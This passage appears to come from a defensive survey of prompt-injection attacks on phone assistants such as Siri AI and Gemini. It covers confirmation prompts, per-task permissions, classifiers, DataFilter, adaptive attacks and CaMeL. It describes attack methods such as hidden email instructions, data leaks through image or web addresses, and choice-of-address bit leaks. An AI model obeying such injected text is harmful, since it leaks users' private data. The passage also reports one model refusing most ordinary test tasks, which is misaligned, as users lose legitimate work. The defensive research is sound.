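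The confirmation question can also contain text chosen by the attacker. A timer label or message body may be long, in another language, or worded to sound like part of the system's sentence. The user may lose track if the system reads everything aloud, but if it leaves something out, the user hasn't approved the whole action. For such requests, the assistant should probably wait until the user can look at a screen.

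The system should also check how an answer reached it. An operating system can record whether a yes came from the microphone, the touchscreen or an app, and reject it if it came from an app. This would have stopped the attack on Siri AI. A yes through the microphone shows only that a sound reached the device, and cloned voices can get past many checks of who is speaking. The system should therefore ask for a fingerprint, face scan or passcode before unlocking a door or making a payment.

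Sometimes the system has no trustworthy way to ask the user for confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* describes such a gap in the Model Context Protocol. The app running the assistant can ask the user before it passes on a request. The service that receives the request can also ask, but only if the app supports such questions. If the app doesn't, the standard doesn't specify whether the service should go ahead or refuse. Irshad and colleagues' browser refuses unless the user agrees, which also seems the right default for a smart speaker whose owner has left the room.

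## Limiting which apps and data the assistant can reach

Permissions can stop an attack earlier than a confirmation, which comes after the model has chosen an action. An assistant that has no access to the inbox can't forward it, even if an injection makes the model try and the user is distracted. But it also can't answer questions about email, so the problem is how to give the assistant enough access for each request without giving it access to everything the rest of the time.

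### Why app permissions fit assistants badly

A phone permission usually covers one app and one type of data, and lasts until the user withdraws it. This suits an ordinary app, such as a messaging app that looks up contacts, because its reason for using the data hardly changes.

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this model doesn't work for AI agents, which operate across several apps and need different access for each task. "Tell Dana I'm running late" requires Dana's number and the ability to send a message. "What did the plumber quote for the boiler?" requires reading an email but not sending anything.

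Let N(t) be the access that request t needs. If the user grants permissions in advance, the grant G has to cover every request they might make:

G = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ N(t₃) ∪ …

During any single request, an injection can try to use all of G, although the user needs only N(t). Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. The plumber question involves private data and a stranger's text but no way to send anything, while the message to Dana involves sending but no stranger's text. An assistant with standing permission for both meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, even though neither request does.

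### Siri's list of excluded apps

Siri AI has access to apps by default, and users have to remove it. When iOS 27 came out, limiting this access was confusing. Adorno (2026), in *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*, told readers to turn off "Learn from this App" for each app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, instead pointed to "Show Content in Search", according to the news site anoni.net in *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Neither users nor developers could block on-screen awareness, which lets Siri answer questions about whatever the phone is displaying. Someone who had hidden their Signal messages from search could still expose a conversation by asking Siri about the screen.

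In late October, iOS 27.2 replaced the old controls with a single list called Excluded Apps (MacRumors, *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps*, 2026). EFF had campaigned for a setting like this. Its main worry was that text from encrypted messaging apps could leave the phone for processing in the cloud without the user knowing (Klosowski, *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, 2026). The setting also helps with prompt injection, which is a separate concern.

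Siri AI can't read an excluded app's content or answer questions about its screen. If the user excludes Messages, Siri can't read out texts or reply to them. Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, adds that exclusion may stop Siri from drafting emails in Mail or sending texts through WhatsApp, and can remove the app from search and suggestions.

Excluding a messaging app should therefore reduce the danger in three ways. Siri can no longer read the private conversations in it, strangers can no longer use it to put text in front of the model, and an injection from elsewhere can no longer use it to send data out. The rest of the phone stays as exposed as before, so an instruction hidden in an email can still cause Siri to access the calendar.

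The setting is also all or nothing. A user who wants to dictate texts while driving must also let Siri read years of old conversations, even though sending a message doesn't require access to them.

Excluding an app also doesn't cover copies of its data elsewhere. A screenshot of a Signal chat would presumably remain available to Siri through Photos. As anoni.net points out, other people in a group chat may not have excluded the app on their phones, so the conversation could still reach Siri through one of them. Apple's release notes don't list what Siri can still do with an excluded app. For example, iOS 27.2 also lets Siri remember earlier conversations, but it's unclear whether Siri can repeat something from the app that came up in one.

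For users who exclude nothing, the same update also gave Siri access to voicemails, photos attached to messages, the names of people attending calendar events, and Safari's history and reading list. Voicemail stands out because anyone who knows the user's phone number can leave a message.

### Gemini's connections, notifications and screen

Gemini has a safer default for some apps. Its Connected Apps list is opt-in, according to anoni.net's report on EFF's comparison, although EFF found the menus not very intuitive. Signal doesn't support the feature, so Gemini can't open Signal and read its messages.

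Gemini may still see strangers' messages through notifications, which it can read when a connection called Device Assistance is on. This connection seems to serve the same purpose as the Utilities connection that Yair used in his notification attack. Basic functions such as setting a timer also depend on Device Assistance, so EFF expects that most people have it on. A user who turns it off to keep strangers' messages away from the model also loses timers. For someone who wants to keep them, the other protection against Yair's attack, withdrawing the Google app's permission to read notifications, looks like the better choice.

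Another setting, "Use screen and app data", lets Gemini view the phone's screen. It stays active until the user turns it off, and it can't be set for individual apps. EFF has asked Google to let people block both notification reading and screen access app by app, so that someone could allow both for a weather app but block them for Signal.

Settings like these protect the user only if the assistant can't change them. The Android 16 lock-screen flaw that Cluley described let an attacker restore Gemini's access to a disconnected app by naming the app in a request. Widening an assistant's access should require the owner's passcode or fingerprint, and the assistant should have no tool for doing it.

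### Full Disk Access on the Mac

On a Mac, a third-party AI agent can ask for Full Disk Access, a permission that gives access to almost everything, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says the permission exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, calls that "nonsense", since he has granted the permission to app launchers, a news reader and an American football game. But he agrees that Apple's concern about AI agents is justified.

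Apple announced in early October 2026 that it would tighten the macOS disk access permission. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple accused some developers of using the permission in ways that expose people's data without those people fully understanding it. Apple gave no details or date at that point.

In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) links the announcement to a dispute over Muse, an AI agent from Meta. The journalist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had read and uploaded his Messages database without permission. Meta replied that this requires both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. Aten says he declined the connection but later found it switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.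 Heer finds the account confusing, and it's not clear what happened. If Johnson is right, though, Full Disk Access alone was enough for macOS to let Muse read the database, and Aten may not have remembered granting it.

The new controls appeared on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what happens when a user adds an app:

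1. The default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to folders the user picks.
2. To give full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. The Mac then lists the types of data the app could read, and the user has to click a red OK button for each one.
4. The user turns on Full Disk Access, enters a password and confirms the change.

A permanent warning sign then appears next to the app's name in the settings. Developers of backup software can apply to Apple for an exemption that preserves the old procedure.

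Apple is also splitting up a permission that lets an app control the whole Mac. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a report that assistive technologies will get their own category and that users will be able to limit automation tools to particular apps. A user could, for instance, give a tool access to Mail but not Messages.

The extra clicks seem better placed than most permission prompts. People see this procedure rarely, so they are less likely to get used to it, and the easiest choice is now the narrower one. But permissions granted before the update remain in effect, so people who have already given an agent access to the whole disk get no protection unless they change the setting. Tsai's main complaint is that an app still can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones it can access. The app has to include its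 own instructions on where to click, which is a nuisance for honest developers and lets dishonest ones guide users through every red button.

Even the narrower permissions stay in force from one task to the next. An agent limited to Mail can still read an email from a stranger, find private information in the mailbox and send it out.

### Permissions for a single request

A task-scoped permission covers only what the current request needs and ends when the request is finished. For "Tell Dana I'm running late", the assistant would need to read one address book entry and send one message to the number in it. The system would refuse anything else, without having to recognise it as an attack.

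Suppose the user asked about their email a minute earlier, and one message contained hidden instructions that are still in the conversation. The table shows how ordinary code would treat the tool calls the model might now make.

| Requested action | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read Dana's number in Contacts | Read this entry | Allowed |
| Text Dana "I'm running late" | Send one message to this number | Allowed |
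| Read the inbox | None | Refused |
| Forward the inbox to the attacker | None | Refused |
| Text the attacker's number | None, because the number differs | Refused |
| Text Dana a second time | None, because the permission has run out | Refused |
| Text Dana "I've lost my card, please send £200 to this account" | Send one message to this number | Allowed |

In the last row, the attacker stays within the permission. The user asked for that action and recipient, and the message comes from the user's own phone, so Dana has good reason to believe it. An injection could also make the assistant tell Dana something private from the email it read earlier, because the rules can't remove what is already in the conversation. The assistant can still say false things to the user, since speaking a reply requires no permission.

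In this case the user dictated the text, so the system could add a rule that blocks any message other than "I'm running late". That doesn't work for "tell Dana when my last meeting ends", because the assistant has to read the calendar to find out what to write. The system could still restrict the message to a fixed sentence with a gap for a time of day. Someone who sent the user a fake invitation for 11 pm could then make the time wrong, but couldn't insert a request for money.

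Many messages can't be restricted that tightly. If the user asks for a friendly summary of an email, no simple rule separates a good summary from a dishonest one. Information-flow designs such as CaMeL address this by tracking where each piece of data came from.

The rule also has to name the right recipient. If the model chooses Dana's number after reading untrusted text, that text could make it pick the wrong one, which the rule would then allow. Ordinary code should instead look up the number in the address book and ask the user which Dana they mean if it finds two. Speech recognition can also introduce errors. If the assistant mishears "Dana" as "Dina", even a strict policy will name the wrong person.

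### AgentSentry

Cai and colleagues built a prototype of this idea, called AgentSentry. In their example, a user asks an agent to register for an app and fetch the verification code from their email. AgentSentry handles the request as follows:

1. A component called the Task Interpreter turns the request into a structured description of what the user wants.
2. A second component uses security templates, written in advance, to produce a temporary set of rules for that kind of task. For a registration, the rules let the agent read emails that may contain the code, but not send or forward any.
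3. Another component intercepts every action the agent attempts and checks it against the rules.
4. When the task ends, the rules expire.

Each rule has the form

(agent, resource, operation, context) → allow or deny

The resource can be as narrow as emails from one address, and the context limits the rule to one task, for only as long as that task lasts. AgentSentry denies any action that no rule explicitly allows. Nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do, so a system that allowed whatever its rules didn't mention would fail against any new attack they didn't cover.

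The researchers tested AgentSentry on an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The agent had to complete a registration using a code sent by email. The email contained the real code, followed by an instruction to send the user's emails and private information to the attacker. Without AgentSentry, the agent followed that instruction. With AgentSentry running, the agent still read the code and completed the registration, but the system blocked its attempt to send an email.

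The three-page workshop paper demonstrates the mechanism only in that one scenario. It reports no success rates and tests no attacks designed to get around the rules, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often. It also doesn't explain how the Task Interpreter avoids misreading a request, a mistake that would give the agent the wrong set of rules.

The agent did read the malicious instruction. AgentSentry let it read only emails from expected domains, but here the injection arrived in the same email as the code, so filtering by sender couldn't separate them. The attack failed only because the agent lacked permission to send. An injection that stayed within the task, for example by changing what the agent typed into the registration form, might have succeeded.

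Enforcement is also harder on a phone than the formula suggests. When an assistant calls a declared action, such as an App Intent, the enforcement code receives a function name and a recipient, but when it operates the screen, the code receives the position of a tap and has to infer that the button there sends an email. Cai and colleagues' agent could do both, but they don't explain how AgentSentry would interpret a tap. Task-scoped rules therefore seem more practical for App Intents and Android's AppFunctions than for screen operation, at least until the system can reliably identify what each button does.

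### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide what each task needs, and a phone's owner won't write a policy before every text message.

With templates, the company does this work. They suit common requests, because an expert can examine each template in advance and an attacker can't change it by sending an email, but they suit unusual requests badly. For example, the World Cup watch party in Apple's demonstration involved a web search, the message history and a group chat. A template broad enough for "plan a party" would allow so much that it would resemble the standing permission it was supposed to replace.

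Progent, which Tianneng Shi, Jingxuan He and colleagues described in 2025, gives developers and users a small programming language for such rules. A rule can allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and can specify what happens after a refusal, so the agent can try something else instead of stopping. Ordinary code enforces the rules, as in AgentSentry. Google's policy engine, which limits purchases, is similar, but its example rules depend on the action's risk, while AgentSentry's depend on the task.

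Writing rules by hand is laborious, so Progent can also have a language model write them from the user's request. The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo and two other collections of attacks, a much broader evaluation than AgentSentry's. They reported strong security with little loss of usefulness.

Using a model to write the rules brings back some of the uncertainty that the rules were meant to remove. Enforcement is still deterministic, but the model may write a bad policy. If it grants too much access, an attacker has more to use, and if it grants too little, the assistant fails at an ordinary task and the user may turn the protection off.

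When the model writes the policy matters even more than how capable the model is. If it first reads an email that convincingly claims the task requires permission to forward messages, it may include that permission in the policy, and the code will then enforce the attacker's policy. The model should therefore write the policy before the assistant opens anything else, using only the user's request and trusted information, such as the list of available tools.

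This is easy for "Tell Dana I'm running late" but harder for "Send that to her". Understanding the second request requires the earlier conversation, which may contain the stranger's email. Ordinary code could keep a separate record of what the user said and which people and files the assistant has dealt with, and give the policy writer that record instead of the full conversation. If the record doesn't show who "her" is, the assistant can ask the user.

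| Who sets the limits | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in the settings | Once, in advance | Covers every later request in the same way |
| The company, with templates | Before the product ships | Fits unusual requests badly |
| A developer, with handwritten rules | Before the agent runs | Takes expertise and upkeep |
| A model, from the user's request alone | Before the assistant reads anything else | The model may misjudge what the task needs |
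| A model that has read untrusted content | During the task | The attacker can influence the rules |

### Needs that appear midway

An assistant can't always tell from a request which apps and data it will need. If a user says, "Sort out the appointment with the plumber," the plumber may have emailed to ask for the address, a photo of the boiler and a choice of dates. A policy written from the request alone might allow access to the email and the calendar but not the photo library. The assistant learns from the plumber's email that it needs a photo, so that information is untrusted, even though it's probably true.

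If the assistant refused any extra access that a task turned out to need midway, it would be safe but often useless. If it let the model extend its own permissions, an attacker could fool it the way the agents in *Who Asked for My Data?* were fooled. In that paper, the shopping app's demand for a contact's number looked like something the task had turned out to need.

Progent's automatic version updates its rules during a task. This handles genuine needs better than a fixed policy, but each update gives an attacker another opportunity. The researchers reported that it resisted attacks aimed at the model that writes the rules. That result is encouraging, but it only shows how a model behaved against the attacks they tried, so it can't offer the guarantee that a fixed rule does.

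A more cautious design would let permissions shrink automatically but never grow. If P₀ is the policy from the original request and Pₖ is the policy after k steps, then once the assistant has read untrusted content,

Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ unless the user approves the addition.

In the plumber example, the assistant would stop and ask, "The plumber wants a photo of the boiler. Choose one to send?" When the user picked a photo, the assistant would gain access to only that photo and permission to send it only to the plumber's address. The attacks on Gemini and Siri show why the system would have to write the question itself and take the answer directly from the user.

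This brings back approval fatigue if most tasks need several additions. The approach is practical only if the first policy is usually right. Neither AgentSentry's demonstration nor Apple's and Google's published descriptions include a figure for how often that is the case on a phone. The closest evidence is Irshad and colleagues' small test, in which their browser blocked no legitimate actions.

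## Keeping untrusted text from steering the assistant

Permissions limit what an assistant can do once it has read an attacker's instruction. Other defences act earlier, by processing the text or restricting which model may read it. Most make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail. A few use ordinary code to rule out particular outcomes, whatever the model does.

### Screening and marking the text

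Gemini's defences start with classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the emails and files Gemini is about to use. According to Google, Gemini then answers normally, leaves out the suspicious material, or withholds its answer and displays a notice, depending on what the classifiers find. Google trains the classifiers on attacks discovered by its own testers and outside researchers. Gavish explains that Google also generates artificial variants of each attack, so one discovery produces many training examples.

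A classifier can miss an attack or mistake harmless text for one. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider 1% a high rate for wrongly flagging harmless messages. At that rate, an assistant that reads 50 harmless messages a day would lose about one every two days. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that two open classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half, partly because they removed content the agent needed.

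Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model not to trust anything between them. In its guidance for developers, Apple demonstrates this on a tool that fetches posts from a public feed. Ordinary code adds the markers every time, but they work only if the model follows the instruction, and an attacker may be able to word an injection that cancels their effect. Apple therefore calls spotlighting probabilistic, but still recommends it because some models may follow the instruction better than others.

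Google similarly surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore other instructions. The position of a reminder seems to matter. In Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.0, a warning placed after the untrusted text worked much better than an explanation of prompt injection placed before it. But the warning told the model not to reveal the user's private information, which would be a problem when the user wants to send someone their own address.

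### Training models and filtering their input

Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions. Shi and colleagues describe how they did this for Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated many conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
2. They ran automated attacks to find injections that made the model send this information to an attacker.
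3. For each successful injection, they produced a safe reply, in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the rest.
4. They trained the model on the safe replies, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The resulting model did about as well as other leading models on a public ranking, so the training doesn't seem to have made it less useful. But the model learned from examples, so it may not resist an attack that looks different from all of them.

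A filter can also delete the malicious instructions and pass on the rest of the text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to do this. This is difficult because harmless text contains instructions too. If a user asks what is on their to-do list, every item may be an instruction. An early version of the filter stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test set, but only by deleting everything that resembled an instruction. The finished version, DataFilter, also receives the user's request, which helps it recognise the instructions it should keep.

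Across three test sets, DataFilter reduced the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2%. On AgentDojo, the most successful of four types of attack worked 42.5% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o. With DataFilter, none of the four worked more than 1.2% of the time, and the agent completed 79.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 81.4%. Because DataFilter is a separate model, app developers can use it without access to the weights of the model they want to protect.

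### Attackers who adapt

Those figures come from fixed attacks, which the attacker doesn't adjust to the defence. Real attackers can try an attack, see whether it works and change it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested new attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. In one of their automated methods, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, the researchers' software scored them, and the model revised the best ones. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for attackers were near zero for most of them.

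The next table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on four defences. The figures for spotlighting and Meta SecAlign (a model trained to resist injection) come from Nasr and colleagues, those for DataFilter from Wang and colleagues, and those for Gemini from Shi and colleagues. The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
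|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| DataFilter | At most 1.2% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5's training, without Google's other layers | 18% | Up to 94.6% |

Classifiers did little better. The adaptive attack beat PIGuard 71% of the time and three others, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked harmless. Some presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required, which is also how the malicious shopping app obtained contacts. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

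The Gemini result shows how a fixed test can mislead a developer. A set of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues let an automated attacker develop new injections against Gemini 2.5, the best method stole a passport number in 53.6% of tests using email and 94.6% of tests using calendar events. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so its protection extended only partly to calendar events. Google says it has since improved the training. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures.

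Attackers with fewer advantages than Nasr and colleagues assumed can also get past some defences. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and their attack on the classifiers used information about how confident each classifier was, which a stranger sending an invitation to a Gemini user couldn't see. The attacker in AutoDojo is much weaker. It doesn't know which defence is in use, observes only how often an injection succeeds, and revises each injection six times with the help of a commercial language model. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack's success rate from zero to 28.0% when the defence was PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% when it was DataFilter. Before Google added defences to Gemini 2.0, developing a highly successful injection against it cost less than $10.

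Combining defences helps, though probably less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. If two defences each missed 10% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But an attacker who tests against both will look for injections that beat both. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the added warning, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. If the 6.2% rate held for real users, an injection sent to 1,000 people would still work on about 62 of them.

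### The test on Apple's on-device model

Apple's operating systems include a small language model that other companies' apps can use. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attack on this model by researchers at RSAC, the company that runs the RSA security conference. They believed that Apple filtered both the model's input and its output, but they couldn't inspect the filters or the model's weights.

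The researchers combined two known techniques: a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model carry out whatever task accompanies it, and a way of writing text that the filters didn't recognise but the screen displayed normally. In tests with 100 random prompts, the attack worked 76% of the time. In the published example, the model insulted the user.

RSAC argued that an attacker could also manipulate data in an app that used the model, such as fitness records or family videos. That seems plausible if the app lets the model act on such data, but the published test shows only control over the model's output. The test also didn't involve Siri AI, which Apple released later. RSAC estimated from the number of App Store reviews that between 100,000 and 1 million people used apps the attack could affect, but this figure is very rough.

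RSAC told Apple about the attack in October 2025 and saw no sign that anyone had used it on real victims. It advised users to update to iOS 26.4 or macOS 26.4, in which Apple had strengthened its protections.

### Removing data, images and links

Redaction means removing sensitive data before it reaches the model. In Apple's tea app example, a user's past orders help the agent recommend teas, but they may also contain personal information that the agent doesn't need. Ordinary code replaces this information with a placeholder, so even a successful injection can't make the model reveal it.

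This guarantee covers only what the code recognises as sensitive. The code can find a card number by its format, but a sentence such as "I'm seeing a divorce lawyer on Tuesday" has no predictable format. In Apple's framework, the redaction lasts for only one call to the model, so the code has to repeat it for each call. Redaction also doesn't stop an injection from making the assistant delete photos.

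A personal assistant needs much of the data that redaction would remove. In some cases, the model could work with a placeholder, and code could put the real value back after the model finishes. For example, the model could address a message to a placeholder for Dana's number, and the phone could then fill in the number.

Other rules apply to the model's output. Gemini's software doesn't display images from outside addresses, so a leak like EchoLeak, in which an image's address carried the stolen data, fails even if an attacker controls Gemini's whole reply. Microsoft has been less strict. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated an image leak in Copilot Chat, and Microsoft didn't commit to fixing the leak because it didn't consider it a vulnerability. Gemini also removes ordinary links that Google's Safe Browsing database flags as suspicious. This protection is weaker because it depends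 on the database being right about each address.

The rules about images and links apply only to Gemini's replies. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes how the company found these replies so restricted that it looked for a way to send data out through Gemini's tools instead. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* explains that an injection could make the tool Gemini uses to read web pages request an address containing the user's location and saved information. Nothing had to appear in the chat, so neither rule applied, and Gemini didn't ask for confirmation. Google has since fixed this.

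An assistant that refuses to put private data in a web address can still leak a little of it through its choice of which address to visit. If an attacker lists N harmless addresses and assigns a meaning to each, that choice reveals up to log₂ N bits. With 1,024 addresses, one request can reveal 10 bits, so two are enough for a six-digit login code, which needs about 20. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* raises this possibility when discussing OpenAI's defences, and suggests that an agent shouldn't visit the same address twice in one session. That would make longer messages harder to send but wouldn't stop the leak.

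Google's policy engine also has rules for "tool chaining", which presumably limit which tools Gemini can use after it has used certain others. For instance, a rule could stop Gemini from opening a web address after reading an email. No wording in the email could get around that rule, but it would also stop Gemini from opening an emailed link when the user asked it to.

### CaMeL: a plan made without reading the notes

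In all the measures so far, the same model reads the untrusted text and decides what to do. Willison, who named the lethal trifecta, proposed splitting these jobs between one model that plans the task and sees only trusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but can't use any tools.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, develops this idea into a full system. Several of its designers worked at Google DeepMind. Suppose a user says, "Send Dana the document she asked for in our last meeting," and the assistant has access to the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

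**Planning.** The planning model receives the user's words and a description of the available tools. It hasn't seen the notes. It writes a short program:

```
notes   = get_notes("last meeting")
title   = extract(notes, "document Dana asked for")
file    = find_document(title)
address = look_up_contact("Dana")
send(address, file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the notes. It passes them to the reading model, which is used only to return the document's title. The interpreter stores the result under the name "title", and the planning model never sees it.

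**Labelling.** The interpreter attaches a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the label records where the value came from and who may read it. The labels have to follow the data when the program combines values. If v is computed from a and b, then

Sources(v) = Sources(a) ∪ Sources(b)

Readers(v) = Readers(a) ∩ Readers(b)

If the assistant merged notes that Dana may read with a salary list that only the user may read, only the user could receive the result.

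Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy checks the tool call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies the call. A simple policy would allow send(r, d) only if r ∈ Readers(d), meaning that recipient r is allowed to read document d.

Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes telling the assistant to send the company's payroll to an outside address. The planning model never reads the instruction, and the program has no step that sends anything to that address. The attacker can at most make the reading model return "payroll" as the title. The program would then try to send the payroll to Dana, and the policy would deny this if she isn't allowed to read it.

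If the user had instead said that Dana's address was also in the notes, the attacker could have replaced it, but the check would have stopped the document from going to anyone without permission to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's defence against a changed recipient or file name this way.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. The text can still influence which steps run if the plan contains a choice, such as "if the meeting is cancelled, tell Dana". It can also make the assistant send Dana the wrong document, provided Dana is allowed to read it. If the user only wanted a summary of the notes, the attacker could make the summary false.

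The labels also depend on information that a phone may not have. An online document usually comes with a list of people who can open it, but a photo or a text message doesn't. Someone would have to write rules for these, or the assistant would have to ask the user each time, which would bring back approval fatigue. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans as programs in a restricted form of Python, and some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance that a program won't leak anything.

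### How many tasks CaMeL can still do

In independent tests, CaMeL has done very well against attacks but badly at ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, compared the two on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks, less than half of what the model managed without a defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models.

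*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* states that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The choice of model may partly explain the discrepancy, since writing a correct program before seeing any data is difficult and GPT-4o-mini is small and old. Tool descriptions also matter, because CaMeL's planner has to know the format of a result in advance, while an ordinary agent can work it out by looking at the result.

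Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added this information before testing five models on industrial tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If that trend continues, newer models should lose less, but even 13 points is a lot for a product whose users can switch the protection off or buy another phone.

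The main cause is that CaMeL commits to a plan before it reads the data, and better models won't remove it. If the notes say that Dana wants the document by post, the program has no step for that. Most defences that use the user's request to decide what is allowed share this problem. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) judged that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle tasks in which the right action depends on instructions the agent finds during the task.

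### When one agent passes text to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that in a system of several agents, such as Gemini's, protecting each agent with CaMeL isn't enough. In their three-agent system, the user asked for a summary of job applications from a database to be sent to a colleague named Julie. Someone had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

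The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the text as data. But the orchestrator then wrote a request to the messaging agent that included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so when its planning model read the planted text, it added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and values. The orchestrator can send the messaging agent the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient", but the content goes through the values channel, with its labels, and never reaches the messaging agent's planning model.

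Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across the five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. With CaMeL in each agent, this fell to 0.2%, and every remaining successful attack used the gap between agents. With separate channels, no attacks succeeded. On the industrial tasks, the separate channels lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

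Individual models differed widely from the 12.9% average. Without any added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Newer models resist these fixed attacks better, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests. Claude Fable 5 was also overcautious, refusing 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it detected that the test was about prompt injection.

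### Delay and open-ended requests

These tests used typed requests, and a spoken conversation leaves less time for checks. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second to an AgentDojo task, which takes GPT-4o about three seconds without it. Someone waiting for a written answer might not notice the delay, but an extra half second of silence is awkward in conversation. CaMeL will probably add more, because it writes a complete plan before fetching anything and then calls a second model for each text it reads.

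Many spoken requests, such as setting a timer or turning on a light, don't need these checks because the assistant can carry them out without reading anything a stranger wrote. It could reserve the slower checks for requests that involve emails, invitations or web pages, and say something like "checking your notes" while they run.

Vague requests are harder to protect. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything, "pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and payee to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the choice of action to text someone else may have written. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open tasks, compared with 43% to 64% on the others. With the PIGuard defence and an adaptive attacker, the rates were 54.2%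 for the most open tasks and 17.3% for fully specified ones. An injection in a to-do list can be written as another item, so it doesn't have to look like an attack.

Some stricter systems resisted attacks on open tasks. With Progent, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, however vague the request was. This was partly because such systems often gave the agent read-only access, which also prevented it from doing what was on the list.

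People probably speak to assistants more vaguely than they type, especially while driving, although AutoDojo doesn't test this. A voice assistant could make a vague request specific by reading the list aloud and asking the user which item to do. If the user answers, "Book the dentist," the planning model has a clear instruction from a trusted source. "Do the second one" is less safe, because the planner then needs the text of the second item.

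### When the instruction and the data are both sound

CaMeL relies on knowing which words are the user's. This is easy with text, because the request comes from the keyboard and the email comes from a tool. Software can also separate a typed question from the audio file it refers to. It could give the file only to a reading model with no tools, so a recording made with AudioHijack might produce a false summary but couldn't add a step to the plan that sends an email.

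A microphone doesn't separate the user's request from other sound. If the user asks a question while a video is playing, both end up in one recording. This is also a problem for spotlighting, because software can put markers around a file but not around one of several overlapping voices. If the assistant treats everything the microphone picks up as the user's request, the planning model receives the attacker's words directly, and CaMeL's guarantee no longer protects the user.

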